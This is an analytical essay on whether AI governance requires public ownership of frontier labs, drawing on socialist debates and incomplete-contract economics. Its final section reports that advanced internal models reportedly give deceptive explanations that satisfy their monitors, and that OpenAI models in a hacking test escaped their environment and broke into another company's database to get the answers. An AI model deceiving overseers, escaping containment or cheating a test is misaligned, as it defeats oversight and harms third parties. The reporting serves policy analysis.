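# Does Governing AI Require Public Ownership of Superintelligence?

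## The claim and its versions

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on authority where one party is vastly more capable than the other, reports that heads of major AI laboratories project that superintelligence will arrive within years. It also reports that the British House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026, and that more than 133,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's call for international action against uncontrolled development. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of new technology.

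A government that wants a say in a project to build superintelligence can, broadly, either regulate the company that runs it or own that company. The European Union's AI Act takes the first approach. The precondition claim is that regulation alone cannot work, because nobody can govern AI development unless the public owns superintelligence, through the state or some other collective body.

Regulation here means binding public rules on a firm that someone else owns, such as duties to test a model, disclose the results, report accidents or pay for harm. The political theorist Markus Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, calls ownership private when people or bodies outside the state hold the property rights, and collective when the state or another publicly controlled body holds them. Nobody can own machine learning, which is a set of mathematical methods, but OpenAI can own GPT-4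 and shareholders can own OpenAI. Anyone calling for public ownership therefore has to say what would be owned. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* lists models, chip plants, data centres and software start-ups as different candidates. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable models of their time.

Owning a firm usually brings a right to part of its profits and a right to decide what it does, but these rights can be held separately. As Furendal points out, millions of people may hold shares in a listed company while its managers run it, and a state that voters don't control could own every factory without giving the public any power. Laws also limit both rights, since tax law gives the state some of the profit and safety law forbids the owner from using the machines in certain ways. So "control" here will mean the power to decide what a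 firm does, whoever legally owns it.

The precondition claim is that public ownership is necessary for governing AI, meaning that AI cannot be governed without it. People often respond as if the claim were that ownership is sufficient, meaning enough on its own to bring governance about. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for fire but not sufficient. When Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that public ownership "is no guarantee of democracy", it denies that ownership is sufficient, not that it is necessary. A long list of badly run state companies would not count against the precondition claim either, but a case of control without ownership would.

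The opposite confusion is just as common. Mazzucato and Gernone (2024) call AI regulation necessary but insufficient, and want governments to shape markets as well as restrain companies. Their position is much milder than the precondition claim, and it implies that regulation is worth having.

### Three versions

The strong version of the claim is that no rule on an AI firm has any effect without public ownership. The threshold version is that rules work on today's systems but will fail once AI reaches superintelligence. The legitimacy version is that even if rules work perfectly well, only ownership gives the public its rightful say over a technology that will change everyone's life.

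| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Without public ownership, no rule on AI firms has any effect | One binding rule that made a private AI firm act differently from how it would otherwise have acted |
| Threshold | Rules work now and fail at superintelligence | A private developer of superintelligence that a rule still restrains; until then, only indirect evidence from rules that keep their hold as models and firms grow stronger |
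| Legitimacy | Rules may work, but only ownership gives the public its rightful say | An arrangement without public ownership that gives the public an authorised, enforceable say in the main decisions |

The strong version is the easiest to test because a single counterexample would refute it. People's Policy Project (2026), a think tank that supports public ownership, offers a possible counterexample when it notes that President Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model although the government owned no part of the company.

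Nobody can test the threshold version directly before AI reaches the threshold. The definition also leaves it unclear when that would be, since a system can far outperform people at some kinds of work long before it does so at almost all of them. If nobody, owner or regulator, could control a superintelligence, the claim would be trivially true, because governing AI would be impossible with or without public ownership. That would give no reason to nationalise a firm (transfer it, or a controlling part of it, to the state). Defenders of the threshold version therefore need a further premise, that a public owner would keep control that a regulator would lose.

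Evidence can settle only part of the legitimacy version, because "rightful" is a moral word. Furendal states the reasoning best. Voters already influence AI indirectly, by electing the people who write the laws. But the people who make decisions inside the companies have no mandate from the public, and on a reasonable view of democracy it is not enough for their interests to happen to match the public's. He adds the political scientist Robert Dahl's argument that whatever justifies democracy in governing the state must also justify it in governing economic enterprises. Furendal concludes only that democratising AI "might very well require" a change in ownership.

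Governing AI might not require public ownership. Post-war Germany required companies by law to put workers' representatives on their boards, and this required no public shareholding. Lewis (2026) recommends the model to the British left in *Re-Reading Crosland for a New World*. The case is only suggestive, because the seats went to employees rather than the public at large, but it does show that the law can put outsiders on a private firm's board.

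### An older quarrel about banks and industry

Socialists argued over the same claim long before computers existed. Lenin made it about banks in *The Impending Catastrophe and How to Combat It*, written in 1917, shortly before the Bolsheviks took power in Russia. Without nationalisation, he wrote, "no effective control of any kind over the individual banks" was possible, because bankers could hide their dealings behind doctored balance sheets, fictitious companies and hired figureheads. He argued that abolishing commercial secrecy would not be enough to expose these dealings, but that if all the banks were merged into a single state bank, the state would know where the money went.

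Under this plan, depositors and shareholders would lose no money. Lenin wanted control and, at least in this pamphlet, was content to let them keep the income.

Lenin also raised the obvious objection that Germany and the United States regulated their economies impressively without nationalising their banks. He replied that their regulation had the wrong effect, squeezing workers while it protected bankers' profits, because those states served the bankers. His complaint had shifted from whether a state can control what it does not own to whose interests the state serves when it exercises that control. The same shift appears in socialist writing on AI.

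Britain tested the argument in practice when the Labour government elected in 1945 nationalised a number of industries. The party then split over whether to continue nationalising. Aneurin Bevan, on the left, wanted public control of the "commanding heights of the economy". Anthony Crosland answered him in *The Future of Socialism* (1956). As Lewis recounts, the book set the aim of British socialism as reducing inequality through better services and redistributive taxes on a growing mixed economy.

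Crosland's case began with who ran large firms. He wrote that top management was "independent not only of the firm's own shareholders" but increasingly of the property-owning class as a whole, in a passage that Labour and Capital's *What would Crosland say now?* (2011) reproduces. Before the war, companies short of cash had to listen to their bankers. By the mid-1950s they kept a larger share of their profits, normally enough to cover all of industry's investment with a good deal to spare, so they had less need to obey the people who supplied outside money. In Crosland's view this change alone made it "rather absurd" to talk of a capitalist ruling class.

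Skidelsky (1998), in *Ownership in a Post-Collectivist Society*, sums up the position that ownership was irrelevant because managers, trade unions and governments now made the decisions. Crosland trusted laws, regulations and the "countervailing power" of the unions to keep capitalism under control, according to The Independent's *Tony's in his grotto dispensing capitalism*. He did not rule out public ownership, but he wanted each proposal to be justified by its contribution to socialist aims. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader and Crosland's ally, gave a related warning in the same year, quoted in Harrison's *Retreat from Industrial Democracy*, that people should take care not to credit public ownership with results that came from a different political system.

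Crosland's premise fits today's AI companies badly. They depend on outside investment, and *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, published in Jacobin, cites a Bloomberg report that financiers plan to put some $700 billion into the industry in 2026. In several technology firms, the owner also runs the company. Furendal's example is Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive. Crosland may still have been right about what governments can do, but anyone who wants to apply his conclusion to AI has to show that public rules can bind firms whose owners are in charge. His account of idle shareholders does not show this.

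Opponents in Crosland's own party denied that governments had such power over private firms. Richard Crossman (1960), a Labour politician, wanted the public sector to dominate the private one because "no Government is able to give orders to Big Business." He explained that public services depend on taxing company profits, and that a chancellor who taxes too hard provokes so much avoidance that revenue falls. But governments can still collect tax below that point, so even Crossman was describing a state with limited power over private firms rather than none. Lewis, writing in 2026, thinks later events count against Crosland on this point, since successive governments let the tax system decay until in some respects it helps the rich consolidate their wealth.

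### Who makes the claim about AI

Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism* applies the old argument to AI in its legitimacy version. It argues that democratic socialism is the only equitable way to own and govern AI, because the public produced the material that AI consists of. In one sentence near the end, it goes further and calls existing "political, legal, and regulatory tools obsolete". It does not develop this claim, and elsewhere it says that people could organise AI on socialist lines "even in a regulated market economy".

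Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, argues for nationalization on safety grounds. Politico published his essay in 2023, and the website Portside reprinted it as *There’s Only One Way To Control AI -- Nationalization*. Jennings holds the threshold version of the claim, although the title suggests the strong one. He wants Congress or the agencies to adopt some "garden variety federal regulation" at once, including export controls, reporting duties for developers and watermarks on deepfakes. But he thinks such rules cannot handle "runaway AI", meaning systems that have moved beyond human control. To deal with those, he wants a federal commission to take over the most advanced models, much as President Truman kept nuclear weapons out of corporate hands.

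Jennings's best story is hard to reconcile with his remedy. In 2014 his laboratory was training a face-recognition system on 14,000 faces. A colleague showed it a photograph of his young son, who was not in the collection, and the system picked out the colleague as the third-closest match, though Jennings could see no resemblance. Jennings had the algorithm, the code, the training data and the patents, but still could not work out how the system had done it. Ownership would give a commission the same kind of access, so he needs to explain why it would help a commission when it did not help him.

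By June 2026 the question had reached the US Senate. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times opinion piece, Senator Bernie Sanders asked, "Who will own and control that future?" He proposed that the largest AI companies hand half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for the public. He treats ownership and control together, promising the public both a vote in company decisions and a share of the money. He still sees some use for rules in the meantime. A day after the piece appeared, Trump signed an order giving the government early access to the most powerful models for security vetting, and Sanders welcomed it.

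That detail comes from the World Socialist Web Site (WSWS), which attacks Sanders from the left and is one of the most likely places to find the strong version. In its article, the WSWS demands the expropriation of the technology corporations under workers' control and says that the share plan "would do nothing" to address the crisis or improve the conditions of a single worker. That criticism is aimed at a plan for part-ownership, and the article makes no general claim about safety rules. The WSWS also doesn't think the state is helpless against private firms. Repeating Lenin's reply to the German example, it fears that a government will harness AI companies for war.

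Workers' Voice, another socialist publication, comes closer. Cooper, in *Bernie Sanders’ meeting with tech CEO sparks discussion on public ownership*, calls full public ownership under the democratic control of working people "the only solution", and says wealth funds "will mean nothing" while land and banks stay private. This argument is again aimed at funds. Cooper does not extend it to rules, though one could stretch it that far, because he thinks the plan will be ineffective so long as companies can buy politicians, and bought politicians will not write strict safety law either. He also dismisses even the full nationalisation of AI, taken alone, as "peanuts".

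Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for nationalization on the grounds that AI is dangerous, likening it to a weapon of mass destruction. He opens by attacking a draft bill that Anthropic supports. As he describes it, regulators would block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. In objecting that this threshold is too high, he assumes that a lower one would do some good.

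None of these writers states the strong version outright. It appears mostly as a slogan, or as the position that critics of nationalisation find convenient to rebut. People who call for public ownership of AI mostly defend one of the other two versions.

### The argument from collective authorship

Many of the same writers also make a different argument. AI models learn from text, images, code and recordings that billions of people made. The companies mostly took this material without asking or paying, so the public has a claim on the result. Sanders and Current Affairs both make this argument. The WSWS, which agrees with Sanders on little else, says of his account of the taking that "all of this is true". Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* calls the reasoning "simple and compelling".

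Furendal has examined the argument more closely than anyone else here, and he asks what it establishes. For a working artist whose pictures went into a training set, a licence and a fee looks like a fairly simple remedy, and it leaves ownership of the model unchanged. Licensing doesn't work for everybody else, because one person's browsing history or forum posts are worth almost nothing until someone combines them with millions of others. Services that help people sell their own data typically earn them between $5 and $15 a month. The contracts are poor guides too. Programmers who had answered questions on Stack Overflow since 2008 found that its terms let the company sell their answers for AI training, which few of them could have foreseen when they signed up.

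He therefore treats the data as a commons, held by everyone together, that the companies have enclosed. Thomas Paine made a similar argument about land in the 1790s. He held that the earth was common property, so those who fenced it off owed something to everyone they shut out, and he proposed a grant to each person at age 21. The philosopher Philippe van Parijs defends a basic income on similar grounds, as a fee that producers pay for using what we all inherited.

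One serious objection is that a company that copies the internet leaves it in place for others to copy, whereas land that one farmer fences is lost to the next. Another is that the companies also contribute labour, cleaning the data and paying people to correct the models. Furendal answers that the first firms took the commons at an unrepeatable moment, when good human writing was plentiful, cheap to collect and not yet mixed with machine output. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future*, a libertarian reply to Sanders, rejects the whole approach, arguing that every new technology borrows from what came before and "influence does not create ownership".

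Even if the argument succeeds completely, Furendal thinks it shows only that the companies owe fair compensation. A tax that funds a capital grant or a basic income could provide that while leaving the companies entirely in private ownership. Sanders himself points to Alaska, which has paid its residents dividends from oil revenue for decades. Cooper objects that Alaska's fund never put the oil companies under democratic control. Both are right, because residents receive the proceeds but the companies still run the oilfields.

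The precondition claim is about what it takes to govern a dangerous technology, which is a separate question from who is owed for the training data. If the developer of a superintelligence had paid for every word of its training data, nobody would have an authorship claim against that developer, but the system would be just as hard to govern. Conversely, the public would be owed a share of a harmless model that learned from everyone's unpaid work, even though there would be almost nothing to control. Collective authorship can establish whom a government should pay, but whether the government must own the firm before its rules will bind depends on what an owner can do that a regulator cannot.

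## What ownership gives that rules do not

A law on AI firms has to set out in advance what the firms must do. For example, it can require them to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons and to hand over the results by a certain date. But its drafters cannot list every decision a firm will face over the next five years, because many will concern products and dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls how he and Sanford Grossman came to ask, in 1983, who has the right to make the decisions that a contract leaves out.

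*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) separates the specific rights that a contract lists from residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever no law or contract has already decided. It defines ownership as holding these residual rights. In the paper's simplest example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book and then finds that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract has no clause about a second run, whoever owns the press decides whether to have one.

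*An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* explains that an owner's control rights cover only what earlier contracts, custom and law leave open. A frontier developer decides how long to test a model, whom to let use it and what to do about a worrying test result, unless a law or contract has settled the matter. Regulation takes such decisions from the firm one at a time, while public ownership would transfer all the remaining ones at once, including those that nobody has foreseen.

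### When ownership makes no difference

If a government could foresee everything, it wouldn't matter who owned a firm. David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz formalized this idea in 1987 and called it the Fundamental Privatization Theorem. If a government auctions off a state firm with a contract that fixes what the buyer must do in every possible situation, the buyer has no discretion, and the firm does exactly what it would have done under public ownership. Nobody can write such a contract, but the theorem implies that any difference between owning a firm and regulating it has to come from things the government cannot foresee, describe or enforce.

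Several familiar arguments for public ownership concern things a government could also secure by contract. People often defend state ownership of the post office by arguing that a private firm would stop delivering to remote places. Shleifer replies in *State versus Private Ownership* that the government already tells its own postal service where to deliver, so it could put the same instructions in a contract with a private company. A government that wanted every citizen to have cheap access to an AI model could likewise set the price in a contract.

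A government doesn't need ownership to share in a firm's profits either, since it can tax them. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, point out that one company can acquire part of another's profits by contract, and needs to buy the other company only if it wants control. So whether rules can replace ownership depends only on the control rights.

### What an owner can do with the leftover decisions

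Hart's example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract, and ten years later its wording turns out to let the mine supply high-ash coal, which is cheap to dig but expensive to burn. The plant can offer to pay for cleaner coal, but the mine can charge a great deal for it because hauling coal from elsewhere costs even more. Economists call this hold-up. If the plant had bought the mine, it could order the cleaner coal and dismiss a manager who refused.

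*Private Profits and Public Business*, in the Texas Law Review, describes how a contractor can demand concessions on price or quality when the government must buy something that only one firm can sell. An army that had built its planning around one company's AI model would be vulnerable to the same demands.

Ownership also changes how employees behave. Hart and Moore treat ownership as the sole power to exclude people from using an asset. An owner can dismiss one employee and keep the rest, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. In their example, a chef on a yacht could learn, at a cost of 100, a cuisine that one rich passenger would value at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with both the skipper and the passenger. His share would be 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef splits the 240 only with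 the passenger, because the skipper is easy to replace. His share would be 120, so he learns it.

AI researchers need computing clusters and model files for their work, so a state that controlled access to these would give researchers a reason to care what it wanted. Hart and Moore also argue that assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner. A government that took over a lab's models but rented the data centres would still have to bargain with whoever owned them.

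The power to dismiss people is worth less when nobody can replace them. Hart says that buying the mine would achieve little if the mine manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge raise for digging the cleaner coal. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* credits Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and "an irreplaceable labor force" with his return. A state that nationalised a lab would depend on much the same people, and they could resign. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects more generally that Hart's theory assumes the owner's rights are perfectly enforced, when measuring and enforcing anything takes resources.

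### The Hart-Shleifer-Vishny model

Public ownership has costs, or governments would do well to own everything. The argument so far leaves those costs out, so it favours owning whatever you depend on. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) include them in their model in *The Proper Scope of Government*. They had prisons mainly in mind, but they note that the contract in the model can be read as a regulatory policy, since regulations have gaps just as contracts do.

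A government and the manager of a facility agree on a basic service and a price. The manager then chooses how much effort, e, to put into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager also chooses how much effort, i, to put into improvements, which are worth β(i) after their own costs. The effort itself costs e + i. Neither the cuts nor the improvements breach the contract. Both sides can see e and i, but neither can prove them to a court, so the contract cannot specify them. The two sides then renegotiate and split any gains equally.

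Society gains c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i relative to the basic service. In the conditions below, a prime marks the effect per unit of a little more effort, so c′(e) is the extra saving per unit from a small increase in e. Each condition sets the benefit the decision-maker takes into account equal to 1, the cost of a unit of effort.

| | Cost cutting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
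| Private ownership | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public ownership | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

Under private ownership the manager owns the facility and can cut costs without asking anyone. The manager keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage, so b′(e) drops out of the condition. The manager earns money from an improvement only if the government agrees to a higher price, and then gets half the gain.

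Under public ownership the manager needs permission for both, so the manager and the government bargain over the savings minus the damage. But the government can also replace the manager and keep part of the idea's value. The share lost if the manager leaves is λ, a number between 0 and 1. The manager bargains over that share and gets half of it.

Private owners therefore cut costs too much and improve quality too little, while public managers do too little of both. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower. Private ownership is clearly better when cost cuts do little damage to quality. The case for public ownership is clear when the damage nearly cancels the savings and either improvements hardly matter or public managers are about as motivated to make them as private ones.

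### A worked example about safety testing

The numbers here are illustrative and describe no real lab. Let e be effort spent on cutting safety testing, for instance by shortening evaluations or hiring fewer testers. Suppose that c(e) = 8√e, b(e) = 6√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = 0.5. (Hart and colleagues assume that damage grows at least in proportion to effort. Here it tapers off, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The conditions still pick out the right answers, because the savings minus the damage, 2√e, also taper off.)

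At the social optimum, cuts satisfy 1/√e = 1, so e = 1, and improvements satisfy 2/√i = 1, so i = 4. A private owner considers only the savings from cuts and solves 4/√e = 1, so e = 16. The owner receives half the value of improvements, so i falls to 1. For a public manager, λ/2 is 0.25, so e = 1/16 and i = 1/4.

| | e | i | Savings | Damage | Improvements | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
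| Social optimum | 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Private ownership | 16 | 1 | 32 | 24 | 4 | −5 |
| Public ownership | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | about 2.2 |
| Private, with e capped at 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Without a cap, the private lab leaves society worse off than if its manager had made no changes. The public lab does better mainly because it changes little. It cuts almost no testing, but it also makes few improvements and achieves less than half of the best possible surplus.

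Suppose instead that cuts do less harm, so that b(e) = 2√e. The private owner still chooses e = 16 because the owner ignores damage, but net surplus rises to 11. Public ownership yields about 5.7, so private ownership now ranks higher. The private lab is still less safe, but its savings are large and the model lets savings offset damage. Some people will object that money saved on testing can't compensate for a more dangerous product, and the model gives no grounds for rejecting that objection.

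### Adding a rule

In the first case, with the more harmful cuts, a law that caps e at 4 raises the surplus under private ownership from −5 to 3, which beats public ownership without requiring a purchase. The cap does not need to be precise. Any cap below about 5.5 would also beat public ownership, and even a complete ban on cuts would yield 3. The best cap, at e = 1, yields 4, one short of the optimum, because a cap on cuts does not encourage improvements.

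The comparison depends on λ. If the public manager were irreplaceable (λ = 1), public ownership would yield 3.75, and the legal cap would have to be between about 0.25 and 2.25 to do better. Being irreplaceable gives the manager bargaining power, which improves the outcome in this model because it makes the manager work harder, whereas in Hart's coal mine it did harm by letting the manager hold up the owner.

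The cap also works only if someone outside the firm can check it. If nobody outside can observe e, the owner ignores the law and chooses 16 as before, and the surplus goes back to −5. But occasional checks may be enough. A fine of 1 for each unit of e would lead the owner to choose e = 4, as the cap does. If inspectors could detect and prove only one cut in ten, a fine of 10 per unit would have the same effect on average. Fines stop working when the required amount exceeds what the firm could pay, which is a real possibility if the harm is a catastrophe.

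Prison contracts show what the gaps look like in practice. The American Correctional Association has 463 standards for adult prisons, which many private contracts can draw on. Hart and colleagues found that most of the standards require a prison to have a written policy on a subject without specifying what the policy should be. The standard on physical force allows it for self-defence, protecting people and property and preventing escapes, "and then only as a last resort", which leaves much to the guards' judgment. An AI law that required every lab to publish a safety policy but set no minimum for its contents would have the same weakness.

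A different failure occurred at a New Jersey detention centre that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. The contract specified what kinds of workers ESMOR should hire, but the company met those terms with guards whose experience was in watching goods in warehouses. ESMOR also broke the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service did not do what it could to enforce them. Better drafting might have closed the hiring loophole, but the training requirements were already clear and needed someone to enforce them.

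### Seeing and proving

The case for ownership thus rests on what regulators cannot verify. In the model, the government can see the manager's cuts (e) but can't prove them in court. Public ownership helps because an owner can refuse permission for the cuts without proving anything. If the manager could also hide the cuts from the government, the government would not know there was anything to refuse.

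Ownership doesn't automatically give access to more information. Grossman and Hart assume that any audit an owner can order of a subsidiary is also possible when the subsidiary is a separate company, though they allow in a footnote that the right to audit may be a residual right. That exception could matter a good deal for AI, because an owner can investigate a new question when it arises, whereas a regulator may have only the inspections that the statute provides for. But Jennings owned his face-recognition system outright and still could not explain what it had done.

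Ownership is therefore most useful for problems that an insider can recognise but an outsider can't prove. Suppose a lab's testers run every evaluation the law requires but choose the easy versions, and everyone at the lab knows it. An owner could replace the head of testing immediately, while a regulator would first have to show that the lab had broken a rule, which it may not have. Ownership adds much less when the regulator can prove the breach, and it may add nothing when the lab's own engineers don't understand the problem. How much regulators can observe inside AI firms today is a factual question that the theory leaves open.

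The law can also change who decides unforeseen cases without changing who owns the firm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea of residual rights to personal data, where the important right is deciding about uses that nobody imagined when the person consented. India's data protection act limits consent to the purpose specified at the time, so the person keeps that right even though the company owns its computers. No holder of the right is ideal. Companies exploit unforeseen uses, individuals tire of repeated requests, and a trustee acting for them may have other interests or be influenced by the companies.

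A licensing law for frontier AI could work in a similar way, by forbidding any large training run or release that the regulator hasn't approved. The regulator could then veto even the kinds of runs and releases that the drafters never imagined. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization*, an essay about how the US government will come to control AI labs, doubts for related reasons that ownership would add much to the government's other powers. Ownership would add something, because a veto can only stop things, while an owner can also tell a lab to move its best researchers from products to safety.

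Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more radical objection to the whole theory in 1999. They argued that clever contracts can cover even facts that no court can check. Hart explains their scheme with his coal mine example. The mine manager states her costs, and the power plant may challenge her. If it does, she pays a large fine to a third party and then gets an offer to supply coal at a price halfway between her figure and the plant's. If she accepts, she proves that she lied, because she would lose money at that price if her figure were true, and the plant collects the fine. If she declines, the plant pays a fine for its false accusation. If both sides are fully rational, she tells the truth from the start.

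If such schemes worked, regulators could use them to learn the truth about safety testing, and ownership would have less of an advantage over rules. But Hart knows of nobody who has used one. He concludes that the people who write contracts aren't fully rational, and he has since changed his theory to allow for that. His explanation is plausible, but it makes the case for ownership depend on how people behave as well as on logic.

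### An owner who cares about safety

The private manager in the Hart-Shleifer-Vishny model has no personal interest in quality. In *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, Besley and Ghatak consider projects that both sides care about, and conclude that whoever values the benefits more should own them, even if the other side does all the investing. In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity. If the government owns the school, the charity knows that the government will keep any improvement going, so it pays nothing, and the government won't spend 2 to gain 1. If the charity owns the school, it still needs the government's help to complete the improvement. The two split the total value of 6, so the government gets 3, which is more than the 2 it spends, and goes ahead.

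This is a better argument for public ownership of AI than anything in the prison model. Protection from an AI disaster is a public good, because protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection available to others and nobody can be excluded from it. If the public values that protection more than the company does, then on Besley and Ghatak's reasoning the public should own the lab even though the company has all the expertise. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2010), in *Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods*, shows that this conclusion doesn't always hold when some of the people involved are indispensable, as the best AI researchers may well be. Besley and Ghatak's result also concerns only which owner would do better. The precondition claim requires that the public have no control under the worse arrangement, and the result doesn't show that.

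The owner who cares most need not be a state, either, as the charity in the example shows. Shleifer thinks that nonprofit firms often remove what is left of the case for government ownership, since people who can't pocket the savings have less reason to cut corners. OpenAI became a test case when it planned to move control over its most advanced AI from a charity to a for-profit company. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to two state attorneys general, opposed the change. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* lists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz among the signatories. Hart's signature is consistent with his work, since he had spent much of his career arguing that it matters who holds the residual rights. The signatories asked public officials to use existing law to protect the charity's control.

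### What the model leaves out

Shleifer holds that government ownership is likely to be better only where cost cutting can do serious damage that no contract can prevent, innovation matters little, competition is weak and firms don't worry much about their reputations. His example is the president's aircraft, Air Force One. Frontier AI may meet the condition about damage, but it plainly does not meet the one about innovation.

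Whether that counts against public ownership depends on whether the innovation is desirable. The model assumes that improvements are harmless and worth having. But if greater capability is itself the danger, work on capability belongs with e, because it profits the firm and harms everyone else. A slow public lab would then be an advantage. Much of the disagreement about nationalising AI on safety grounds is probably about whether greater capability is dangerous, which economic theory can't settle.

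Hart and colleagues also leave competition out of their formal model, though they expect it to strengthen the case for private supply wherever customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. AI customers can judge whether a model writes good code, but much of the harm from a careless lab would fall on people who never bought anything from it, so competition could make matters worse. Suppose that in the worked example being first to market raises the lab's private gain from cutting tests to 12√e, with the extra 4√e taken entirely from rivals. The lab now chooses e = 36, and net surplus falls to −21. Capping e at 4 would restore the surplus of 3 if inspectors could enforce the cap on every lab. Nationalising one lab would leave the others racing, and neither remedy would apply to a rival abroad.

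The model also leaves out irreversible harm. The comparison between regulations and contracts becomes misleading here, because a legislature can change the law without the firm's consent, while the power plant needs the mine's agreement to change their contract. A government that discovers an unforeseen danger can therefore regulate it afterwards, and private owners keep the decision only until the new rule takes effect. That delay is tolerable for most harms, but not if a lab could do something catastrophic and permanent in the meantime.

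Hart and colleagues discuss this kind of case outside their equations, using the example of a government that has sold its nuclear weapons to a private company. The company might threaten to withhold them in an emergency, or even to use them against the country, unless it received a huge payment. A general could try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. It would have to wait for a company to clearly breach its contract, and "this might be too late."

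That passage partly supports those who, like Jennings and Ackerman, compare AI to nuclear weapons. But Hart and colleagues also think that private firms should design and build weapons, because buyers can specify and test performance and because innovation matters so much. Similarly, a private company might train a powerful model while the state controlled its use, as long as the training itself was not the dangerous part. A legislature could also let a regulator halt a lab on suspicion, which would put a private lab closer to the general's position than to the weapons company's.

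Finally, the basic model assumes a government that wants what is best for everyone except the manager. When Hart and colleagues briefly relax this assumption, they find that a corrupt politician will privatise too much. A company will pay a large bribe for an asset that gives it bargaining power, while a prospective prison warden will pay nothing for a job the state could take away the next day. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs will instead keep too much in state hands. Shleifer's example is Britain, which paid heavily for three decades after the war to keep its coal mines open because the miners' union could bring down a government.

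For AI, the more worrying case may be an honest government in a hurry. The public lab in the worked example is safer partly because the government cares about quality and partly because the manager has little motivation. Even if the government ignored the damage completely, the manager would still choose e = 1 rather than 16, because so little of the savings would reach the manager. But Shleifer mentions patriotism as a powerful motivator in wartime, and a government that saw itself in a race with another country could add bonuses and promotions for speed. If it rewarded its managers as fully as a private owner is rewarded, and cared as little about the damage as that owner does, they would choose 16 too.

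## Why rules might fail against firms near superintelligence

According to the threshold version of the precondition claim, rules can restrain AI firms today but will stop working near superintelligence. Its defenders have to explain what would weaken regulators as the models grow stronger. Several factors could do so, and most already exist in mild forms. Evidence from today's systems can show the direction of change, but not how far it will go.

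### Models that outsiders never see

A regulator can test any model that is on sale, but it needs the developer's permission to test one kept for the developer's own staff, and the strongest models are often of this kind. In 2026 the news site Axios published a report based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises the report, the companies' unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that one of them, a version of Claude, helped a mathematician at Anthropic prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Sources also told Axios that the most advanced internal models give deceptive explanations that satisfy the people monitoring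 them.

An unreleased model can still do harm outside the company that built it. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database that held answers to the test and belonged to another company, Hugging Face. The public never had access to these versions of the models, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out.

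Existing law deals poorly with models used inside the firms that build them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the EU's AI Act and the main state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It finds that outsiders can observe signals from released models but not from internal ones. It is also unclear how far some of the rules apply to internal use, and which changes to a model require the developer to reassess it.

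The EU's dependence on the firms became clear in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave a preview to 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations. Britain was soon testing the model itself, while European authorities had almost no insight into it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for information and access, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported. Anthropic invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use the model, but on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the agency did not yet have access, following an American export ban (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

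Much of this changed on 2 August 2026. Until then, the EU's AI Office could only talk to developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Internal models are a harder case, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what developers could report about them, from their capabilities to how staff use them. It suggests including this information in the private reports that SB 53, RAISE and the EU's code of practice call for. Legislators could therefore close much of the gap without public ownership.

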